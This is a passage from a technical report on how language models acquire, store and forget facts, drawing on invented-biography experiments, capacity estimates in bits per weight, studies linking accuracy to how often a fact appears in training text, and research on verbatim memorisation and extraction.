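Souly's and Wei's experiments cover overlapping ranges of tokens per weight, so that ratio cannot fully explain why their results differ. How the researchers measured success may also matter. Souly's models were far past the threshold for noticeable gibberish, so the planted response could have weakened somewhat without falling below it. Wei's measures, such as the probability a model gives to an inserted passage, would detect smaller losses.

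Another possible explanation is competition from related text. The trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so little other text directly affects what the model predicts after it. But thousands of other sentences contain "lighthouse" or "was first lit in", each followed by something other than 1874, and many of them may change the weights that store the date for Port Arden. To test this conjecture, researchers would have to vary the amount of text about related subjects while keeping the number of exposures, their spacing and the size of the model the same. The experiments with the Outlandish texts complicate the idea, because models forgot unsurprising facts sooner than facts that conflicted with common knowledge.

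GPT-3 was so large that it trained on only 1.7 tokens per weight, well below the range in any of these dilution experiments, so it should have been less prone to forgetting than they suggest. But the largest model in the experiments has 13 billion weights, and nobody has checked whether retention keeps growing in proportion to size up to GPT-3's 175 billion. The gaps between examples were also longer in GPT-3's training, where a fact from 100 documents came up once every three billion tokens, compared with once every billion for the planted documents in Souly's largest model.

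The artificial tasks also differ from ordinary facts because each example of a task helped the model learn a rule that applied to all the others. Even at one example every ten batches, a full OLMo run contained about 5,000 examples of a task. No general rule gives the date of a lighthouse, so the model has to learn it from the sentences that state it. The critical width in Huang's theory also assumes that a network needs a separate direction for every feature, but a language model can store facts in overlapping directions.

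The biographies in Wei's experiment are the closest of these materials to ordinary facts, because a model can't work out an invented person's birthplace or date of birth from anything else in the text. With 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the eight-billion-parameter model picked out a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt included most of the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name.

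## When memorised text becomes usable knowledge, and how much a model can hold

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a model could complete a biography but failed when given only the person's name. To study why this happens, other researchers train models from scratch on invented biographies and little or nothing else. They then know every fact the model could have learned, how often each one appeared and in what words. With web text, nobody can rule out that the training data contained the test question in some phrasing.

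### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a model of GPT-2's design on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model what a question looks like, but the answers for the second half appeared only in the biographies.

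With one biography per person, repeated word for word, the model recited the training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. The table shows the results of varying the training text while keeping the model and training settings the same.

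| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five with different wording and order | 96.6% |

More repetition of the same text did not help, so the improvement came from variety. Mixing the questions into the original training text, instead of saving them for later, also made the facts usable. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the second half of the people, even with only one biography per person. It first learned the facts about people whose questions it had seen, and later connected this knowledge to the biographies.

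Training on varied biographies of some people also made facts about other people easier to extract. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography in random order rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Using general text instead of the celebrity biographies didn't have this effect, so the added text has to resemble the text that states the rare facts.

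GPT-3's training text was closer to the varied biographies than to the repeated ones, because a fact stated in 100 documents usually came in many wordings. A fact found in only one Wikipedia article was repeated in identical words, which makes it harder for a model to learn to use. Articles about better-known subjects may have helped GPT-3 use such facts, as the celebrity biographies did.

### Which words the model ties a fact to

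To find out why varied wording helps, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from a model's internal vectors. They fed the model a biography and placed a probe just before each attribute. When each person had one fixed biography, the probe could not identify the employer above chance until the position right before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 99.5%. With five varied biographies per person, it was 99.9% accurate at the first position tested, before the text had mentioned any attribute.

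The first model had apparently linked the employer to everything before it, including the birth date, city, university and major. A question containing only the name lacks most of these cues. The second model had linked the employer to the name. The results of another probe, which read only a person's name, closely tracked how well each model answered questions after fine-tuning. Probes show what information the vectors contain, but not how the model uses it.

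*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a transformer with a single attention layer. In this analysis, a word receives less attention if it appears with many different answers. When each person has only one biography, its phrases help identify the answer. When each person has several differently worded biographies, each phrase appears with more answers, so attention shifts to the person's name.

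They also checked the effect on larger models, including a Pythia model with 160 million weights. When trained on one biography per person, the Pythia model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 95.8% of the time on training biographies and 15.4% of the time on new wordings. With five biographies per person, the figures were 95.4% and 94.7%.

### Facts that work in only one direction

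A model that can answer questions in new wordings may still fail when a question reverses the fact. Suppose the training text always names the lighthouse first, as in "The Port Arden lighthouse was designed by Ada Quill." The model may learn to name Quill when asked about the lighthouse, yet fail to name the lighthouse when asked about Quill. Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a fair test needs a valid inverse. For example, asking which lighthouse was first lit in 1874 is not a valid inverse if several lighthouses were first lit that year.

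The linear associative memory from the discussion of Muon shows why reversal can fail. Storing a fact adds u vᵀ to a grid of weights, where v represents the lighthouse and u its designer. The two possible queries give

(u vᵀ) v = u · |v|² and (u vᵀ) u = u · (v · u)

The first query returns the designer. The second should return v but instead returns a multiple of u, which is zero if u and v are perpendicular. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. After training on only one direction, the model gives the correct reverse answer exactly the same score as the wrong ones.

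Recent models still have this problem, although it doesn't mean that they lack the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and estimated that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason before answering. These figures cover all kinds of questions, but the direction of the question was one of two systematic causes of failure.

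### A plateau before the first fact

The biography experiments described so far test models at the end of training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked learning during training in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a model with 44 million weights and usually 64,000 invented people. They wrote a new biography each time a person appeared in training, and tested the model with sentence templates they had not used in that person's training biographies.

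The model learned in three phases. It first quickly picked up general statistics, such as which universities were possible answers. It then stopped improving, predicting attributes only as well as a model with no information about individuals. After this plateau, it began to learn which attributes belonged to which person.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so each person had appeared roughly the same number of times by the time it ended. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that during the plateau, attention heads learn to carry information from the name to the position where the model predicts the attribute. Until they do, most of the error signal reaches irrelevant words instead of the name.

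To test this, they trained new models from scratch but replaced their attention patterns with those of a reference model at various stages of training. With patterns from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than untrained ones, probably because the reference model had first learned to attend to the type of attribute instead of the name.

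Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau. When the i-th most common person appeared with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. But after the plateau, the model learned the rarest people more slowly because they came up less often. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally avoided much of this tradeoff. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people learned 97.7% of their attributes, equivalent to 63.3% across all 128,000.

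By these figures, with 128 biographies per batch, the model saw each of the 83,000 people about 25 times, which was enough for nearly perfect recall in new wording. Each person's attributes, drawn from lists, carry about 59 bits of information, so the model had stored only about a tenth of a bit per weight. It had plenty of spare capacity, and nearly all of its training text stated the facts being tested. Both advantages are smaller for a rare fact in web text, but the model may already have learned attention patterns from common facts by the time the rare one first appears.

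Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases in the same order with batches of 32 to 512 biographies, adjusting the learning rate for each batch size. The largest of these batches held at most about 260,000 tokens, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3's.

### What later training does to the first facts

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its predictions about the original people became much worse, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people increased the damage. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop in performance.

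As soon as the model learned about familiar people, it also started to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar ones. This was part of the difficulty, because new training first had to undo those answers. Attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, and a small network without attention reproduced the main features of the collapse. This suggests that the damage occurs mainly in the MLP layers, where new associations overwrite old ones.

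Training on people the model had already encountered didn't cause a similar collapse. In one run, accuracy on people who had been rare in the original training rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Training on new people caused sharper forgetting than in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where invented facts were mixed into ordinary web text. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger shift in their own training data. Pretraining on a well-mixed collection should therefore do less damage than switching abruptly to new people.

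The theory of Wang, Shang and colleagues describes where such training eventually leads. In their simplified transformer, the associations stored for each word move towards the frequencies in the current training text, wherever they started. Training only on new text therefore erases old facts completely in the long run. Penalising changes to important weights slows the process without altering its destination. Replay of old text does alter it. If a share α of the text is new, the target becomes

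(1 − α) · (old frequencies) + α · (new frequencies)

Their tests on multi-layer models agreed with the main predictions. Even 10% replay preserved a substantial amount, and replaying one biography of every person worked better than replaying two biographies of half the people.

They also had the model generate its own replay text. With equal amounts of new and replayed text, first-token accuracy on the original people was 19% when the model was prompted with random snippets and 56% when it was prompted with the snippets that received the most attention. The lesson for pretraining is that a fact itself needs to recur, because replaying other facts protects it less well. The theory assumes a single layer and one-token answers, so it can't predict how quickly a fact fades in a model like GPT-3.

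### Thresholds in mixed training text

Biographies usually make up a small part of a model's training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web pages and found abrupt changes in what models learned. They trained models with 70 million weights on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. The models learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and accuracy rose only once the share passed about 30%.

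Longer training didn't remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million weights still scored close to zero after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each person's biography about 3,000 times. Recall also jumped as model size increased at a fixed share, from almost none of the biographies to most of them.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited storage. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with storage M as C + A/M^α. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by αA/M^(α+1), while one more bit spent on a fact lowers it by roughly the fact's frequency f in the training text. Storing the fact pays off only when

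f > αA/M^(α+1)

This resembles the ranking by frequency and strength in Huang and colleagues' theory, but it also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. With the measured α of 0.283, the threshold should be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28. A separate test, in which people appeared at different frequencies, gave an exponent of 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

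This result is relevant to the near-constant number of examples that Souly and colleagues found. The number of mentions a model needs is the threshold frequency multiplied by the amount of training text. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the measured exponent means this number falls only slowly, as size to the power −0.15, so a model ten times larger would need about 30% fewer mentions.

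The theory also predicts that removing some biographies can help a model learn more, and the experiments confirmed this. If the biographies' total share of the text stays fixed, each remaining one appears more often. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, but keeping only half of them raised its accuracy to 37%. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy was nearly zero because each person still came up too rarely.

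An extrapolation made for this report suggests that limited storage may not have been the main obstacle for GPT-3. In the 32-billion-token runs, the threshold for a model with 70 million weights was about one biography of a given person per 107 million tokens. Extending the measured exponent to 175 billion weights gives a threshold of one per roughly 900 billion tokens, which is three times GPT-3's entire training text. This assumes the law holds over a 2,500-fold increase in size, and at its threshold the small model had been trained on each biography about 300 times by the end of the run. GPT-3 may therefore have had room for facts that appeared too few times in its training text for it to learn.

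### Measuring storage in bits per weight

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If a birth month is equally likely to be any of 12, learning it takes log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits. A model that gives the correct month a probability of one half has stored about 2.6 of those bits, because one bit of uncertainty remains. Adding up these amounts for all the facts and dividing by the number of weights gives the model's storage in bits per weight.

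Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, applied this measure to models with 1 million to 500 million weights and up to 20 million invented people. Each person's attributes carried 47.6 bits, and the names added a few more. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models consistently stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. This held across different depths, widths and kinds of facts. With 100 exposures per fact, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per weight. Fine-tuning tests confirmed that the models could use nearly all of this knowledge to answer questions.

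Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the precision of trained models' weights to 8 bits with almost no loss of knowledge. At 4 bits, the models stored only 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. They also found that models without any MLP layers still stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can hold facts too. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut storage per weight by a factor of more than 1.5, which suggests that MLP layers help most when training is short.

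Mixture-of-experts models used their storage almost as fully as ordinary models. With 32 experts per layer, they used only 8.8% of their weights for each token, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per weight after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times as much after 100.

The researchers used larger batches for larger collections of people, from 24 to 1,536 sequences of 512 tokens in the runs with 1,000 exposures. The maximum stayed near 2 bits, so the largest batch (0.8 million tokens) did not prevent a model from filling its storage. But they also changed the learning rate and the amount of training, so this isn't a controlled test of batch size.

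Other text made a much larger difference. When seven eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, almost none of whom appeared twice, storage of the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures. Compared with 100 exposures and no other text, the loss was threefold at 300 exposures and 1.3-fold at 1,000. Additional text that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm. The effect therefore depended on how much new information the other text contained, as well as on its length. Starting every useful biography with a special marker reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Source names such as "wikipedia.org" might have a similar effect in ordinary training text.

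### Why other estimates differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Every token carried 11 bits, and no pattern could help the model predict it. They measured storage by how much the model shortened the best possible description of the training set:

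stored bits = (bits needed without the model) − (bits needed with the model)

They increased the number of sequences until this amount stopped growing. They measured verbatim memorisation of random strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the wording around them.

The number of exposures also affected how much the model stored. Each run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so the model saw each sequence about 500 times in a set of 4 million and about 250 times in a set of 8 million. It stored about 18% less than its maximum with the smaller set and 45% less with the larger one. Morris and colleagues expected it to reach that maximum with more training. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision didn't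 add storage.

| Source | What the model stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | about 0.8 |

The last row comes from small transformers trained to attach arbitrary labels to inputs. That estimate is far from the others, which suggests that capacity depends on the task and training method as well as the number of weights. All four estimates are amounts that training achieved, and a better algorithm might store more.

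### An estimate for 175 billion weights

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 175 billion weights would hold 350 billion bits, or about 44 gigabytes, enough for the attributes of about seven billion of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. At 1 bit per weight it would hold 22 gigabytes, and at Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits it would hold about 79 gigabytes.

None of these numbers measures what GPT-3 learned. The factual estimate comes from models at least 350 times smaller, trained on facts that all appeared equally often. GPT-3 also used its weights for grammar, style, reasoning and fragments of memorised text. Measuring its factual storage would require a complete list of what it could have learned, which no one can compile without its training data.

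GPT-3's training was also far too short to fill this storage with such biographies. An invented biography averages 73 tokens. Filling 175 billion weights at 2 bits each, with 1,000 exposures per person, would take about 540 trillion tokens, about 1,800 times GPT-3's training text. Even storing 1 bit per weight, with 100 exposures per person, would take about 27 trillion tokens, or 90 times GPT-3's training text. Training on text that states facts more densely would take fewer tokens, but the gap is so large that GPT-3 probably stored far less than 44 gigabytes of facts.

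Researchers also disagree on how much factual information there is to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a model with seven billion weights, would cover all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates concern different collections and methods, but they show that a model's capacity in gigabytes is a poor guide to which facts it knows.

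### From storing examples to storing shared features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied what happens when training data contains more information than a model can hold. They used a tiny network that compressed each input into two numbers and was trained to reconstruct the input from them. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, with only a few active at a time. When there were only a handful of training examples, the network stored the examples in superposition, giving each its own direction in the two-dimensional space, spaced evenly like the corners of a polygon. When there were very many examples, it stored a few of the features in superposition instead.

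Between these two regimes, the network performed worst on new inputs, so test error rose and then fell again as the dataset grew. This pattern is called double descent.

Morris and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models trained on web text. Error on new text peaked when the information in the training set was close to the capacity they had measured, and it fell quickly once the set became larger. They suggest that a model has to share information between examples once it can no longer store each one separately. With their largest datasets, models could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages equally often, so the completions came from general patterns instead of memory of the passages.

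An original calculation shows why more data favours shared features. Suppose that a pattern takes F bits to store and saves s bits of prediction error in each of a fraction q of n training sentences. The total saving for each bit of storage is

q · n · s / F

Memorising a unique sentence saves about one bit for each bit stored, however many sentences are in the training data. A pattern saves more as the number of sentences grows. If a pattern takes 10,000 bits to store and saves half a bit in one in every hundred sentences, it becomes the better use of storage once there are more than two million sentences. Until storage runs out, the model can keep both, so training error alone doesn't favour one over the other.

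By the same reasoning, a fact that appears in many documents is a small shared feature. If a year takes 7 bits to store and 100 sentences state it, storing the connection between Port Arden and 1874 once saves up to 700 bits, while storing the exact wording of one sentence saves only the bits in that sentence. This is one reason training on large, varied datasets might favour knowledge that the model can use in new wordings, as long as the fact recurs often enough for the model to learn it.

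Most of GPT-3's training text was repeated too little for the model to settle into storing examples. Morris and colleagues trained their models on the same sequences hundreds of times, whereas GPT-3's training used less than half of its Common Crawl pages. GPT-3 could therefore lower its error on the next page mainly by learning things that recurred elsewhere.

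## What released models know and how often their training data said it

In experiments with invented biographies, researchers know how many times the model saw each fact. For facts that a released model learned from the web, they have to estimate this by searching the training text, which is possible only if the developer has published it. The estimates are rough, but researchers have still found that models answer questions about often-mentioned subjects far more accurately than questions about rarely mentioned ones.

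### Counting exposures in a real corpus

To estimate how often training data states a fact, most researchers count passages that name both of the things the fact connects, because a search for one exact sentence would miss every paraphrase. For the invented fact that Ada Quill designed the Port Arden lighthouse, they would count passages that name both Quill and the lighthouse. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes counting single sentences that contain both names, which misses "Port Arden has a lighthouse. Ada Quill designed it." Counting whole documents catches this pair of sentences, but it also catches documents that don't state the fact, such as a travel diary in which Quill sails past the lighthouse.

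Aliases and pronouns cause further errors. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) links each mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia to a unique identifier. It combines the site's own links with software that recognises names and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In a test on 1,000 subjects, this approach found more correct passages than ordinary text searches for 66% to 80% of the subjects, depending on the type of search. Adding aliases to the text searches made them worse, because an alias such as "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. When a search with aliases returned many passages, only 27% of them were about the right subject.

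Mentions of something under one name may not help a model answer a question that uses another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, taking alternative names from the titles that redirect readers to Wikipedia articles. The Pythia model with 12 billion weights correctly gave David Guetta's occupation but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes a model answered correctly only when the question used the less standard name. Changes in spelling or punctuation did little harm, while abbreviations and pseudonyms often changed whether the answer was right.

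Nishida and colleagues then compared accuracy with two counts, one of the exact name used in the question and one of the person or thing under any name. When the question used the standard name, the count of that name predicted almost nothing after they adjusted for the total count. Mentions under other names therefore seem to help, and a count that leaves them out is too low. But the relationships were weak. For the 12-billion-weight model, the correlation between accuracy and the total count was 0.15 after adjusting for the exact-name count.

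### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They ran name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each trivia question, they identified the question's main subject and its answer, then counted the documents that mentioned both.

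Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. The number of documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy much less well. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar trend for GPT-3, but they had to estimate its counts by scaling up those from a smaller open collection of web pages.

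A document that the software counts as relevant doesn't always state the fact. In a manual check of 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. A count of ten relevant documents might therefore include only three or four that state the answer, and it omits an unknown number that the software missed.

Questions about rare subjects might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which shows that the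 documents contributed to the correct answers.

The retraining test doesn't show how much each additional document helps, because it removed all of them at once. The deletions also removed about 30% of the training text and shortened training by the same proportion. For questions with few documents, both versions of the model did poorly and the deletion made little difference. Some correct answers to these questions may have come from guesses or from statements that the count missed, so BLOOM's 25% is not evidence that ten documents are enough to learn a fact.

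Gottesman and colleagues confirmed the main result with their more careful counts. They trained 12 models of up to one billion weights on the annotated Wikipedia text. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views did, a common measure of popularity. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer ones.

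### A curve in model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and obtained 8,913 references. A checking service compared each one with publication databases, field by field, and a language model judged whether it was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a measure of quality between 0 and 1. For the 16 models that use all their weights for every token, the best fit was

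quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in the catalogue OpenAlex, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a model with 405 billion weights, the formula gives 0.81 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. For a model with eight billion weights, it gives 0.26 and 0.04.

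This curve explained 60% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic, compared with 42% for model size without topic frequency. Smith and colleagues also report that fits of recall to model size within single model families explained 74% to 94%. But each of those fits used only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well by chance. The equivalent fit across all 16 models explained 79%, so fitting one family at a time improves the prediction less than a comparison with 60% would imply.

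The formula comes from a picture of storage in superposition, where facts occupy nearly random directions in a space of N dimensions. Their overlaps, typically about 1/√N, create background noise whenever the model tries to recall a fact. If the strength of a fact's own signal grows with its frequency f as f^b, the model can recall it only when

f^b > 1/√N

A larger model has less noise, so it can recall rarer facts. Smith and colleagues present this as motivation for the curve rather than a derivation, because the argument requires several assumptions that they can't test separately with their data. Other formulas might fit equally well.

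The number of publications on a topic is a weak proxy for how often a fact appears in the training text. Nobody outside the companies can search most of these models' training text, and a topic with more papers mainly offers more different papers to name, not more mentions of any one of them. The models could also list any papers on the topic, so they could name a few famous works on a large topic, while a small topic may have none. The fitted numbers reflect this problem. The formula implies that a model ten times larger should do equally well on topics with about 1,600 times fewer publications. But when Gu and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared, using invented biographies, a model ten times larger could learn facts only about 14 times rarer.

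Citation counts come closer to measuring how often the training text mentioned a paper. The real papers named by the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the model with 405 billion. Smaller models recalled mainly the most famous papers, as one would expect if recall depends on repetition. The table shows how reference quality changed with model size in the Llama family.

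| Model size (weights) | References with every detail confirmed | References the service could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% |

The remaining references were mostly partial matches, including real papers with a wrong year, journal or author. The smallest models often reused templates. One with a billion weights gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years.

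Smith co-founded the checking service, but Smith's co-authors tested it against human readers, who agreed with it on 94% of references. More seriously, models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23 for reasons the formula leaves out. Extrapolations are also unreliable. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching a quality of 0.90 on the rural dropout topic would take about 50 trillion weights, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that matching people on trivia questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than a quintillion weights, or 20,000 times as many. The tasks differ, but both estimates are for models far larger than any the researchers measured.

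### Passages that models reproduce word for word

Verbatim memorisation is easier to trace to particular training documents than factual knowledge, because researchers can search for the exact string. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, some of which appeared in only one training document. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains the term for such cases, k-eidetic memorisation, which means that a prompt can make the model produce a string that appears in no more than k training examples.

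According to Xiong and colleagues' summary of the research, models seldom memorise passages that appear only a few times, and doubling the number of copies more than doubles memorisation. Models trained on text without duplicates produced a tenth as much memorised text. Memorisation also grows roughly with the logarithm of model size. Longer prompts bring out more memorised text because they leave fewer plausible continuations, so a model may have stored a passage that a short prompt doesn't reveal.

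In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorisation during training in models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data to memorise 90% of it. They also memorised more before overfitting began, while their predictions on unseen text were still improving. The models memorised nouns and numbers before verbs and adjectives, which matters for factual knowledge because names and years make up most of what a factual statement conveys.

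In another experiment, they trained each model once on a set of new passages, then returned to the ordinary training text. The share of tokens in those passages that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at a higher value for larger models. The researchers concluded that larger models forget less. But larger models also predict more tokens correctly in text they have never seen, so some of their higher final score may come from general skill at prediction rather than memory of the passages.

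Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, address this problem by comparing training passages with similar ones that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training data ends. If N unseen passages serve as controls, the evidence that the model memorised a particular training passage is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

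where the score is the probability that the model produces the passage's ending. With 999 controls, none of which scores as high as the passage, p is 0.001. A small p means that a passage the model had never seen would rarely score so well.

When the test string is short, measures of memorisation need a large correction for text the model could have predicted without seeing it. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of training passages and 1.8% of unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. The correction matters for facts because most factual answers are shorter than ten tokens.

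For longer passages, the same comparison can reveal memorised text that sampling from the model would never produce. In books, a 50-token ending counted as memorised if the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model gave it a probability above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. Even the lower threshold corresponds to an average probability of about 0.29 per token, which is high for literary prose.

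Exact matching can miss memorisation too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives examples of passages that Llama 2 models had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but more than an 80% chance of reproducing with up to five small changes. It also confirms that larger models memorise more. For *The Great Gatsby*, one measure of extraction rose from 1.2% in the model with seven billion weights to 20.9% in the one with 70 billion. For Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, the same measure reached only 0.3% even in the largest model. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise found more verbatim memorisation in models with three billion weights than in models with one billion trained under the same conditions.

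Counts of exact copies have a similar weakness, because training text can help a model complete a sequence even when it contains no exact copy of that sequence. Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 sequences that an OLMo 2 model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained a new model. The new model still completed a substantial fraction of the sequences. It may have learned them from slightly different copies or worked them out from general patterns in the text.

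Whether a model recites repeated text depends on how developers train it as well as on what its training text contains. *Apertus* (2025) trained a family of open multilingual models with a modified loss that leaves out selected tokens, so that the models never train on every token of a passage. It found no verbatim memorisation of passages that appeared up to 128 times, even with prompts of 5,000 tokens.

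### Predicting when a model learns a fact

The number of times a fact appears in the training data doesn't show when a model learned it. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicted this from the training text alone. Each test paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Picozzi measured how strongly the text favoured the correct answer, first by overall frequency, then given the preceding word, and then given the two preceding words. Picozzi counted a fact as learned once the model's preference for the correct answer stayed above a fixed threshold for the rest of training.

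After calibration on other facts, the method predicted when Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million weights would learn a fact. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in the number of training steps. That is fairly precise for a process that spans many doublings of the step count, and it shows that when a model learns a fact depends on measurable properties of the text. But the models only had to prefer the right one of two answers, which is much easier than producing it unprompted, and GPT-3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest of them.

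Picozzi also tested how learning time depends on the amount of context a model needs to tell the answers apart. In "The lighthouse at Port Arden was first lit in 1874", the words just before the year fit any lighthouse, so a model has to use the name several words earlier. Using artificial languages, Picozzi randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to constructions that required less or more context. In the main experiment, facts that required more context took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn. Across three model designs and two further artificial languages, the factor ranged from 1.75 to 2.9. A model can therefore learn two facts with equal counts at quite different times, which is one reason counts predict recall imperfectly.

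Gottesman and colleagues checked their largest model's answers every 20,000 steps to track which facts it learned and forgot. They grouped facts by the number of relevant passages the model had trained on since the previous check. Between checks, the model learned some facts with ten passages or fewer and forgot some with more than a thousand. It both learned and forgot frequent facts at higher rates. The model learned the most in the final stretch of training, when the learning rate was lowest. This fits the evidence from inserted facts that smaller updates disrupt less of what the model learned from earlier text.

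### Traces of training order

If later text gradually weakens what a model learned from earlier text, a finished model should predict text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to samples of its training text and compared it with the order in which the samples had appeared. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, they could also subtract the log probability that an independently trained model gave to the same text.

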